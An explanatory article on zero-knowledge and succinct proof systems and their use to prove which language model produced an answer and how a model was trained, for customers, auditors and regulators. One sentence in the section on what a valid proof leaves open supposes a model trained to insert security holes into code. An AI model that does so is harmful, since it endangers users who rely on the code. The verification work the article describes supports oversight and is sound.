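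The theorem doesn't save any work by itself. Micali (2000) points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that a verifier who receives the longer proof has to take in more data than the original proof contained. Leaving the proof with the prover and asking for individual bits is worse, because a dishonest prover can make up each answer to suit the question and succeed every time.

### Kilian's Merkle tree

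In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this with a Merkle tree. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, set out the exchange:

1. The prover writes the long proof, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
2. The verifier sends random numbers, which determine the positions to read.
3. The prover sends the values at those positions, each with its path of hashes up to the root.
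4. The verifier checks the paths and then runs the PCP check on the values.

The root commits the prover to the whole proof before the prover learns which positions will be checked. To pass with a false claim, the prover must either get lucky in the PCP check or find two inputs with the same hash, which would let it reveal different values for the same position.

That second risk is hard to quantify. If the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, attacking it raises a *T*-step prover's chance of cheating by at most about *T*²/2^λ, where λ is the length of the hash in bits. With a 256-bit hash and 2⁸⁰ steps, that is 2⁻⁹⁶. Chiesa and colleagues also prove a bound that assumes only that collisions are hard to find. For the same prover and a PCP with 2³⁰ symbols, that bound is about 2⁻¹², or 1 in 4,000, ignoring constant factors. No known attack comes close to that success rate,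 but the gap between the two bounds shows how much of the usual confidence comes from treating hash functions as random.

### Testing that the values come from a polynomial

The proofs in the original PCP theorem are far too long to write out in practice. Modern systems instead have the prover make several commitments, and the verifier sends new random numbers after each one. In the squaring example, the prover commits to the eight values of *t* and to eight values of *Q*.

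The verifier then needs evidence that these lists come from polynomials of low degree. None of the three brackets is zero at the eight points, so a prover with a false trace could divide the left side by the brackets at each point and list the results as *Q*, and the equation would hold wherever the verifier looked. But no polynomial of degree 3 fits that list, because the two sides, of degree at most 6, would then agree at eight points, which is impossible if the trace is false.

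The usual test is **FRI**, which halves a polynomial again and again until only a constant remains. To fold *t*, the prover separates the even powers from the odd ones and writes *y* for *x*²:

*t*(*x*) = (6 + 2*y*) + *x*(16 + 13*y*)

The verifier sends a random number, say 4, which replaces the *x* outside the second bracket. The result is 2 + 3*y*. The prover commits to the values of this polynomial at the squares of the original points, and the verifier sends another random number, say 3. The second fold gives the constant 2 + 3 · 3 = 11, which the prover sends.

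To check the first fold, the verifier picks one of the eight points, say 10, and asks for the values of *t* at 10 and −10 (−10 is 7 in this field). The table gives 4 and 0. Half their sum is 2, the value of the first bracket, and half their difference divided by 10 is 7, the value of the second. The folded polynomial should therefore equal 2 + 4 · 7 = 13 at 10² = 15, and it does, since 2 + 3 · 15 = 13. The verifier checks the second fold in the same way.

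A polynomial of degree just under a million takes twenty folds. If the original list is far from every polynomial of low degree, folding almost never brings it close to one, so the prover has to break the folding rule at many points, and a few dozen random checks will very probably hit one of them. The claim that *t*(8) = 16 can be tested the same way, because if it is true, dividing *t*(*x*) − 16 by *x* − 8 gives another polynomial of low degree. Real systems combine all the polynomials using random weights and run the folding test once on the result.

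### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

The verifier in this exchange does nothing but send random numbers until the final check. Silvio Micali, who first presented his construction in 1994, had the prover compute those numbers itself by hashing. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used the same trick in 1986 to turn an identification protocol into a digital signature, and the **Fiat–Shamir transform** takes its name from them. In the squaring example, it works as follows:

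1. The prover commits to *t*. It hashes the full statement (the program, the input 3 and the output 16) together with the Merkle root, and reads the result as the first random numbers, which serve as weights for combining the constraints.
2. It commits to the quotient polynomial, hashes everything so far, and gets the point at which it must evaluate the polynomials.
3. It adds those values and hashes again to get the number for the first fold. It commits to the folded polynomial, hashes again for the second fold, and so on.
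4. After the last fold, one more hash determines which positions to open. The prover adds the values and Merkle paths for those positions and publishes the file.

The final proof consists of the roots, the claimed values, the last constant and the opened positions. Anyone can recompute the hashes to get the same "random" numbers, then run the verifier's checks.

The prover can't simply tailor a false polynomial to the next random number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash and therefore the number. But the hash has to cover the whole statement. In an exercise by Thaler, the hash leaves out the input, which lets a cheating prover work backwards to an input for which its false output passes.

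With a live verifier, a cheat that works once in 2⁶⁰ attempts is hardly worth trying. At one attempt a second, 2³⁰ attempts would take more than 30 years, with only about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The transform also lets the prover make as many attempts as it likes in private, by varying its first message and hashing each version until it gets a number that lets the cheat succeed. Thaler notes that in 2020 nearly 2⁶⁴ evaluations of the older hash function SHA-1 cost $45,000 on graphics processors, and that by 2022 the world's bitcoin miners were computing 2⁸⁰ SHA-256 hashes every 18 hours. The usual recommendation for non-interactive proofs is therefore at least 100 or 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

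Some protocols lose nearly all their security when hashes replace the live verifier. Suppose a cheating prover survives each of 40 rounds with probability 1/3. A live verifier would accept about once in 10¹⁹ attempts. With hashes, the prover can retry round 1 until it gets a number that lets it survive, keep that result, and do the same for each later round, so it needs only about 120 tries in total. Sum-check over a large field avoids this because a cheating prover has almost no chance of surviving any single round.

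### Where a proof becomes an argument

Unlimited computing power doesn't help a prover cheat in sum-check, but it would easily break a SNARK. The prover could try inputs until it found two with the same hash, or try first messages until one happened to produce challenges that let it cheat. Convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, and security depends on nobody being able to find one. This is why SNARKs are called arguments rather than proofs. Micali writes that the reader is convinced because they believe that whatever process produced the proof string had limited computing resources.

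Limiting the prover lets the verifier go beyond questions in PSPACE. Micali shows that a suitably limited prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any question that a computer can solve in exponential time. Most theorists believe this class is larger than PSPACE.

The prover's limits are less certain when the prover is an advanced AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, without affecting any production system. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* lists preliminary and limited progress against Poseidon, a hash function that many proof systems use.

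### Two ways to commit to a polynomial

A polynomial commitment is a short value that fixes a polynomial and lets the prover show the polynomial's value at any chosen point. It removes the main obstacle to using sum-check on a neural network, which is that the verifier would otherwise have to read the weights. A company can commit to its weights once, and at the end of each sum-check it uses the commitment to prove the polynomial's value at the random point.

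A Merkle tree combined with FRI is one such commitment. The main alternative, KZG, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010, uses elliptic curves. These make it possible to publish a number in a disguised form that other people can add, or multiply by numbers they know, but can't reverse. Someone picks a secret number *s*, publishes the disguised forms of 1, *s*, *s*² and so on, and deletes *s*. Anyone can then combine these into the disguised form of *f*(*s*) for a polynomial *f*, and this single value of about 48 bytes is the commitment. To show that *f*(*z*) = *y*, the prover divides *f*(*x*) − *y* by *x* − *z* and sends the quotient's disguised value at *s*. An operation called a pairing lets the verifier confirm that

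*f*(*s*) − *y* = (*s* − *z*) · quotient(*s*).

This is again a test of a polynomial equation at one random point, but here nobody is supposed to know the point.

Anyone who kept *s* could forge a proof for any false *y* by computing a suitable "quotient". Schemes like this therefore need a **trusted setup**. In practice, many people create *s* together, each adding a random factor, and *s* stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their factor.

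A large quantum computer could recover *s* from the published values. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by Google researchers, estimates that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the 256-bit curves that cryptocurrencies use. It also describes "on-setup" attacks, in which an attacker uses a quantum computer once against a setup and then exploits the result indefinitely on ordinary computers.

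Hash-based schemes have no secret to steal, and no known quantum attack comes close to breaking a good hash function. But their proofs are much larger. If the prover commits to a million-row trace at eight million points, a single Merkle path contains 23 hashes of 32 bytes. Following one query through all the folds takes about 270 hashes, or nearly nine kilobytes, and a proof needs dozens of queries. Systems that combine an AIR with FRI are called **STARKs**. The T stands for "transparent", which means they need no trusted setup. Newer tests such as STIR and WHIR need fewer queries than FRI.

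| System | Typical proof size | Typical checking time | Setup | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 128 to 192 bytes | A few milliseconds | Trusted, and new for each circuit | Elliptic curves with pairings |
| PLONK with KZG | Under 1 kilobyte | A few milliseconds | Trusted, but reusable for any circuit up to a set size | Elliptic curves with pairings |
| STARKs with FRI | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | None | Hash functions |

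*Zero-Knowledge Extensions on Solana* (2025) describes the same trade-off for blockchains, where every byte and every checking step costs money. Pairing-based proofs are tiny and quick to check, while transparent systems avoid a trusted setup but produce proofs that take more computation to verify.

None of these systems hides the prover's data automatically. In the squaring example, any four values of *t* reveal the whole trace, because four values determine a cubic polynomial. To get zero knowledge, provers add random values to the polynomials, so the few values they open reveal nothing about the rest.

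### Proofs about proofs

Checking a SNARK is a short computation, so a prover can prove that it checked one, a technique called **recursion**. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a design in which the prover's circuit contains a copy of the verifier, which takes earlier proofs as input. The new proof shows that all of them passed. Repeating this turns many proofs into one, and checking the final proof takes the same amount of work however many went into it.

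A long computation can also be proved one step at a time. *zkStruDul* (2025) explains the method, which works like mathematical induction. Each step's proof shows that the step is correct and that a valid proof exists for everything before it. The first step has no earlier proof to build on, so it uses a dummy one.

Recursion can also combine the strengths of both families. A prover can produce a large hash-based proof, which is relatively fast to make, and then use Groth16 to prove that this proof passes the check. The reader receives fewer than 200 bytes but now depends on the hash functions, the elliptic curves and the trusted setup, since a break in any of them could let a false claim through.

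### Virtual machines that prove their own runs

Designing equations by hand for every program is slow and error-prone. A **zkVM** (zero-knowledge virtual machine) instead uses equations designed once for a whole processor. As zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* explains, a developer writes a program in an ordinary language such as Rust and compiles it to a standard set of machine instructions, almost always RISC-V. The zkVM runs the program and produces a short proof that it gave the stated output. The execution trace records the processor's state at each step, and the equations define what each instruction is allowed to change. Wong notes that STARKs suit this design because a virtual machine does the same thing over and over.

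The convenience of a zkVM creates more work for the prover. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) explains that every instruction becomes a set of constraints for the prover to satisfy, including routine instructions that take an ordinary processor almost no work. A circuit made for one task can leave those out, but it handles branching programs badly. *zkStruDul* notes that if the choice of branch depends on hidden data, the circuit has to include every branch and the prover has to do the computation for all of them.

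Blockchains are driving most of the speed improvements. According to zkSecurity, the Ethereum Foundation aims to prove 99% of the network's blocks within about ten seconds each, on hardware that draws about ten kilowatts.

The Google team behind the quantum estimates wanted readers to believe its figures but didn't want to publish a working attack on the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. It therefore ran the check in a zkVM and compressed the result into a Groth16 proof short enough to include in the paper. Readers can check the proof without seeing the attack. The team had to replace an earlier version after an outside reviewer found a software bug that made false proofs possible.

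## Can a provider prove which model answered?

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell which model wrote the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way. The quality of the answer is weak evidence of which model was used, because cheaper models also give many good answers. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company now serves, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

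### The exact claim

A proof of inference supports a claim of the form "the weights behind this commitment, given this input, yield this output". Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, shows how much detail such a claim needs. Sable is a proof system for models whose weights are public, and its specification contains:

- the commitment to the weights
- the prompt and the reply, as tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes)
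- the rules for generating text, including how much randomness to use, the maximum length and which tokens end a reply
- a random number chosen by the client

Language models usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones, so a provider that controlled the randomness could keep generating replies until it got one it liked. To prevent this, Sable derives the random choices from a hash of the client's number, the commitment, the prompt and the rules. Without the rule for ending a reply, the first half of a genuine reply would also pass, so a provider could cut an answer off before an inconvenient sentence. The client must also see the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider added at the start.

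Once a reply exists, the prover can prove it all at once instead of token by token. A model's prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so a single pass over the prompt and reply gives the predictions for every position. The proof covers that pass and the choice of each token from those predictions.

### Replacing decimals with whole numbers

A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output, but the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so every operation rounds its result and the order of operations matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs change the order of additions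 depending on the software and the number of requests they handle together. If the resulting difference changes one token, every later token can change as well.

The usual solution is **quantization**, which replaces the decimals with whole numbers on a coarser scale. Before each matrix product, Sable divides a row of values by the smallest power of two that brings them all between −127 and 127 after rounding. For the row 1,000, −304, 50, it divides by 8 and gets 125, −38, 6. Rounding the last value from 6.25 to 6 loses some precision.

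The whole numbers must also stay small enough for the finite field. In a field with 17 elements, 3 and 20 are the same number, so a prover could substitute one for the other. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements, and the largest sums in an ordinary matrix product stay below about 540 million. Solberg proves a limit of this kind for every step, so an equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

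The resulting model doesn't behave exactly like the original. Solberg tested an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Its most likely next token matched that of the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Such mismatches don't necessarily make a model much worse. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But if a provider serves the 16-bit model and generates proofs for the integer one, some honest replies will fail the check, so Solberg says the provider has to serve the integer model itself.

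### One layer, part by part

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers. Each token enters a layer as a row of 5,120 numbers. The layer rescales the row (normalisation), mixes in information from earlier tokens (attention), rescales it again, and passes the result through a small network that expands it to 27,648 numbers and shrinks it back. The layer's weight matrices require about 490 million multiplications per token.

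Matrix multiplications are most of the model's work, but they take comparatively little computation to prove. With the sum-check protocol, the prover doesn't have to commit to their result.

Rounding the results afterwards takes more work to prove. Suppose a product contains the number 1,234, which the model has to divide by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, giving 77. To prove this, the prover shows that 1,234 + 8 − 16 × 77, which equals 10, lies between 0 and 15. A result of 76 would give 26 and a result of 78 would give −6, both outside that range. Writing out the number's binary digits would also prove the rounding correct, but it takes an equation for every digit.

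A **lookup argument** instead proves that the number appears in a fixed table. Suppose the table holds the numbers from 0 to 15 and the prover looks up 10, 3 and 10. In a method called LogUp, the prover commits to how often it used each entry, here twice for 10 and once for 3. The verifier then picks a random number Z, and the prover shows that

1/(Z − 10) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 10) = 2/(Z − 10) + 1/(Z − 3).

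If the prover had looked up 26, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 26). No combination of table entries can produce that term, so the two sides would differ at almost every Z. LogUp has one weakness in a small field. In a field with *p* elements, where *p* is prime, adding *p* copies of anything gives zero, so *p* copies of the same false lookup would cancel out. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times *p*, so Solberg splits them into groups of about a billion, each too small to contain *p* copies of a false lookup.

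Tables can also hold pairs of inputs and outputs, and Sable uses these for functions that field arithmetic can't express directly. Normalisation, for example, divides a row by a measure of its size. Sum-check proves the sum of the squares, and a table supplies one divided by the square root. The activation function, a curve that the small network applies to each of its 27,648 numbers, has its own table.

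Attention needs the most lookups when the text is long. For each token, the model computes a score against that token and every earlier one. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. It subtracts each score from the highest one, looks up an exponential for the difference, and divides by the total. The table of exponentials has no entries for negative differences, so if the prover claimed that a lower score was the highest, subtracting the true highest score from it would give a negative number and the lookup would fail.

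| Part of a layer | Method in Sable | Main cost to the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Sum-check | No committed values for the product itself |
| Rounding | Range lookups | 1 to 3 committed values and 2 or 3 lookups per number |
| Normalisation | Sum-check and a table of inverse square roots | 1 committed value and 2 lookups per number, plus a few per row |
| Softmax | Table of exponentials | 1 committed value and 1 lookup for each pair of tokens |
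| Activation function | Table of its values | 2 lookups per number, including the rounding |

Qwen2.5-32B computes attention separately in 40 heads per layer, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens needs about 21 billion softmax lookups. A sequence four times as long, 16,384 tokens, needs sixteen times as many, and attention then makes up about half of the prover's work.

Hardware also slows proving. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips have special units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but provers work with field elements of 31 to 256 bits and have mostly left those units idle. They also timed several provers and found that no single step dominates in all of them. When they ran zkLLM, an older system, on a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, proving values of committed data took the largest share of the time, 36%.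 At 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model in field arithmetic took the largest share, 44%. A chip that speeds up only one step may therefore do little to reduce total proving time.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Early systems such as ZKML (2024) translated models into circuits for general-purpose SNARKs. zkLLM, also from 2024, combined sum-check with lookups and a special protocol for attention, and proved a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The table draws on Xia and colleagues' comparison and on later results. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

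| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verifying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | — |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 seconds for about 32 tokens | — | — |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 (124 million) and Gemma 3 (270 million) | CPU servers | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | — | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
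| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | — |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, about 17 billion used per token) | One H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one CPU core |

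FlashProve handles about 43 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM did, on a model that uses slightly more parameters per token. However, FlashProve ran on an H100, which is a faster chip than the A100 used for zkLLM. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

The systems don't all prove the same thing, however. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say zkLLM covers only specific components, such as softmax. They present DeepProve as the first efficient system for proving every token of a reply. But the models in their tests are tiny by current standards, and Xia and colleagues couldn't get DeepProve to run a model with 7 billion parameters in any configuration they tried. The start-up Attestable handled a far larger model a few months later, but its system is limited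 to 16,000 tokens and relies on integer quantization, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

### FlashProve

FlashProve lets a provider prove which model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare, and released the code in November 2026. The team tested it on Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, using a version that stores them in 4-bit form.

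The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. The limit exists because every proof reveals a few values of the encoded weights, and the random numbers that make the proofs zero-knowledge by hiding the rest can protect only so many proofs. Sable has no such protection. Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 Sable proofs of a secret model could recover all its weights by solving linear equations.

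After answering a request, the provider produces the proof. Like Sable, FlashProve turns the model into an integer function and uses tables for the steps that aren't simple arithmetic. It combines sum-check, Merkle trees, and tests that values come from low-degree polynomials. One inference involves about 2,000 sum-checks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The client downloads 6.5 MB once for the commitment and 18.78 MB for each proof, and can check a proof in 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one.

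Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices:

- **Proving only the parameters in use.** Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The prover's work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token uses, about 4% of the total.
- **Streaming the weights.** The weights are too large for the GPU's 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps them in the computer's main memory (it needs about 290 GB) and loads them in pieces.
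- **Proving requests in batches.** A single request of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute. A batch of 24 takes less than four minutes, or about nine seconds per request. Larger batches are only slightly faster and can exceed the GPU's memory.

Proving an answer still takes far more GPU time than generating it. On eight H100s, FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time to prove each token as vLLM, a popular program for running language models, took to generate it. At the heaviest load tested, it took about 94 times as much. A provider that wanted to prove all its traffic would therefore need 70 to 95 extra GPUs for every one that serves customers. If it proved a random 1% of requests instead, it would need a little less than twice as many GPUs as it would without proving.

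The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the model processes, which far outnumber the output tokens certified. According to Solberg, whose Sable is a competing system, each proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and by default certifies only the next token, which must be the one to which the integer model assigns the highest probability. A batch of 24 proofs therefore certifies 24 tokens of output in nearly four minutes. At that rate, certifying a 500-token reply would take 500 proofs, totaling 9.4 GB, and about 77 minutes of GPU time.

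FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but it doesn't require each token to be the most likely one, because that would reject many honest replies. On two sets of test text, the integer model and the 16-bit model disagreed about the most likely token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, 100 tokens in a row would all match less than 0.1% of the time. The looser test tolerates these differences, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to alter a reply undetected. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes.

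Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping rule, for up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are several times larger than FlashProve's and don't hide the weights. A company with a secret model therefore can't yet get both Sable's full coverage and FlashProve's secrecy. Solberg plans to add zero knowledge and to shrink the proofs with recursion, but has built only parts of that so far.

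### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is true or the model is safe. For example, a provider can prove that its model wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Similarly, a model trained to insert security holes into code will still insert them when the provider proves its computation.

The proof also identifies the model only by its commitment, so someone has to connect that commitment to a name. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. The public can't do this for a secret model, so customers have to trust the provider or an auditor who has seen the weights. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by demanding proofs during its tests. If customers later receive proofs under the same commitment, they know their answers came from the weights the evaluator tested,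 even if neither they nor the evaluator has seen those weights.

Each proof covers only its own request. A provider that knows which customers ask for proofs could give them the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. Customers are safer asking for proofs at random after they have received their answers, because the provider can't then change which model it used. A provider can still refuse to produce a proof, or refuse to answer until a customer sends a random number that leads to a reply the provider likes, so customers need to count refusals.

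According to Razzaq, Anthropic's list of possible uses includes helping regulators confirm that hardware is serving a model, as part of rules on the pace of AI development. Proofs of individual answers could contribute to this, but they don't identify the chips that produced the answers or show what else those chips were doing. A company could prove every answer it gives to customers and still use the same machines to train an undeclared model.

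## Can a training run be proved?

A proof of training shows that a developer started with certain weights, applied a declared procedure to certain data, and ended up with the committed model. A proof of inference takes the model's weights as given. Regulators could use proofs of training. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for models with systemic risk at about 10²⁵ training operations, but it relies on developers to report how many they used.

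### The claim for one step

Training repeats the same basic step, sometimes millions of times. Each time, the program runs the model on a small batch of examples (the forward pass), works back through the layers to calculate how the error depends on each weight (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights a little. Most methods also keep a running record of past adjustments, called the optimizer state, which affects the next adjustment.

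Suppose a model has a single weight, *w* = 3, and predicts *w* times its input. For the input 2 it predicts 6, but the correct answer is 10. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient (the rate at which it changes with *w*) is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. The optimizer state is a number *v*, currently −16. The update rule first halves *v* and adds the gradient, which gives −16 again. It then subtracts an eighth of the new *v* from the weight, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. A prover that falsely claimed *v* had been 0 would get 4, so the commitment has to fix the optimizer state as well as the weights.

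The statement for step *t* is that

(*W*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁) = Update(*W*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *B*ₜ),

where one commitment fixes the weights *W*ₜ and the state *S*ₜ, the next commitment fixes the new weights and state, and *B*ₜ is the batch that a declared rule selects from a committed dataset. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a prover bound by such a statement can't use examples from outside the approved data, skip or reorder updates, or change settings such as the learning rate, except with negligible probability. Any randomness, such as the shuffling of the data, has to come from a committed seed. Otherwise the prover could choose the examples for each step to suit itself.

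The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than inference because it is long, often randomized, and carries its state from one step to the next. Each step also takes more computation, because for every matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass usually needs two more, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the gradients of the weights. The prover has to account for all the intermediate values. Xia and colleagues report that a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one step of a restricted kind of training on a model with 7 billion parameters. The prover could run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handled the layers one at a time.

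The backward pass needs its own equations for the steps that aren't simple arithmetic. Where a network replaces negative numbers with zero, the backward pass also blocks the error signal at those positions. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, found a way to prove both at once. For each number *z*, the prover supplies its absolute value *m* and a digit *s*, which is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. The proof then has to establish three equations:

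- *z* = *m*(2*s* − 1)
- output = *ms*
- gradient passed back = gradient received × *s*

For *z* = −5, *m* is 5 and *s* is 0, so the output is 0 and no gradient passes back. The verifier picks a random number *r*, multiplies the second equation by *r* and the third by *r*², and checks the sum of all three. If any of the three is false, the summed equation holds for at most two values of *r*.

### Chaining the steps

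The commitment at the end of one step is also the commitment at the start of the next, so a verifier can tell if a step is missing. A long run would produce too many proofs to check one by one. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, uses recursion to avoid this problem. After each step, the prover publishes a commitment to the current model and one proof that covers the whole run so far. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps came before. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop training.

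zkDL instead stacks the matrices from many layers and steps and proves them together. It can ignore the original order because the prover commits to the numbers on both sides of every activation, so no part of the proof has to wait for another. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, returned to recursion for recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and reuse the same weights at each position. Their prover took 70.1 seconds per step for a network with 12 million parameters, and the final proof is only 165 kilobytes.

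These networks are thousands of times smaller than a large language model. To reach bigger models, researchers have used **LoRA**, a method of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that keeps the original weights frozen. It adds a small correction to a weight matrix, which is the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 8 contain about 82,000 trainable numbers instead of 26 million. The prover still has to prove the forward pass through the whole model and the propagation of the error back through it, but not the gradients or updates for the frozen weights.

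In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this to models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, took more than nine minutes to produce commitments and then about four minutes to prove one step. Each step used a single training example. If both stages have to be repeated at every step, 1,000 steps would take more than nine days on one GPU. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the step itself.

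| System | Model | Proving time per step | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Image network, 10 million parameters, 64 examples per step | Under 1 second | — |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image network, 10 million parameters, 16 examples per step | 22 minutes, later about 15 | About 0.1 seconds |
| SUMMER (2025) | Recurrent text network, 12 million parameters | 70.1 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | LoRA on 3 to 13 billion parameters, one example per step | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
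| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | LoRA on a model of unreported size, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds |

These times show which experiments are feasible to prove, though they aren't directly comparable because the networks and hardware differ. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has 50,000 training images. Training on it for 400 epochs with 64 images per step takes about 313,000 steps, which zkDL could prove in less than four days at just under a second per step. Kaizen uses 16 images per step and takes 15 minutes for each proof, so it would need about 35 years for the same 400 epochs.

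### Proving the result instead of the run

A developer can avoid these costs by proving something about the finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, take this approach. "PoT" stands for proof of training, but the system proves only that a committed model reaches a claimed loss on inputs that an auditor chooses. (For a language model, the loss measures how little probability it gives to the actual next token.) The order of events is essential:

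1. The auditor fixes the measure and the range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting loss.

If the developer saw the texts before committing, it could train the model on them and get an excellent but meaningless loss. The proof covers a forward pass but no backward pass or optimizer, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They got these figures by adding up measurements of separate operations on made-up data, not by timing a complete proof of a real model.

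A model's loss can be evidence of what it was trained on. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. That means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. An auditor could also measure the loss on a particular text, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorized it.

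But the proof would be just as valid if the developer had copied the model from a competitor or trained it on data it had promised not to use. If a paper claims that a new training method works better, the proof can confirm that the new model has a lower loss than an older one, but not that the method caused the improvement.

In ZKAudit, an earlier system, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Auditors can then request any calculation on the weights and data, with a proof of the answer. Liang and colleagues list its time as 328 seconds per training step for a network with 3.5 million parameters.

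### A design for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to verify pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. The developer commits to a record of the whole run but proves only randomly chosen parts of it:

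1. Before training, the developer writes an exact specification of one step, including the layers, the number format, the order of additions, the optimizer and the rule for choosing batches. It publishes a hash that combines the specification's hash with Merkle roots for the dataset and the initial weights. The specification stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one step on them and proves it, which shows that the specification describes a program its machines can actually run.
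3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes them in a chain of hashes.
4. Devices called network taps, attached to the cables between servers, hash the messages that pass through.
5. Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove.
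6. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the selected calculations and produces the proofs.

Without the taps, every commitment would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The strongest version uses taps that the auditor owns. A weaker version, which developers could install sooner, uses network cards with signed software.

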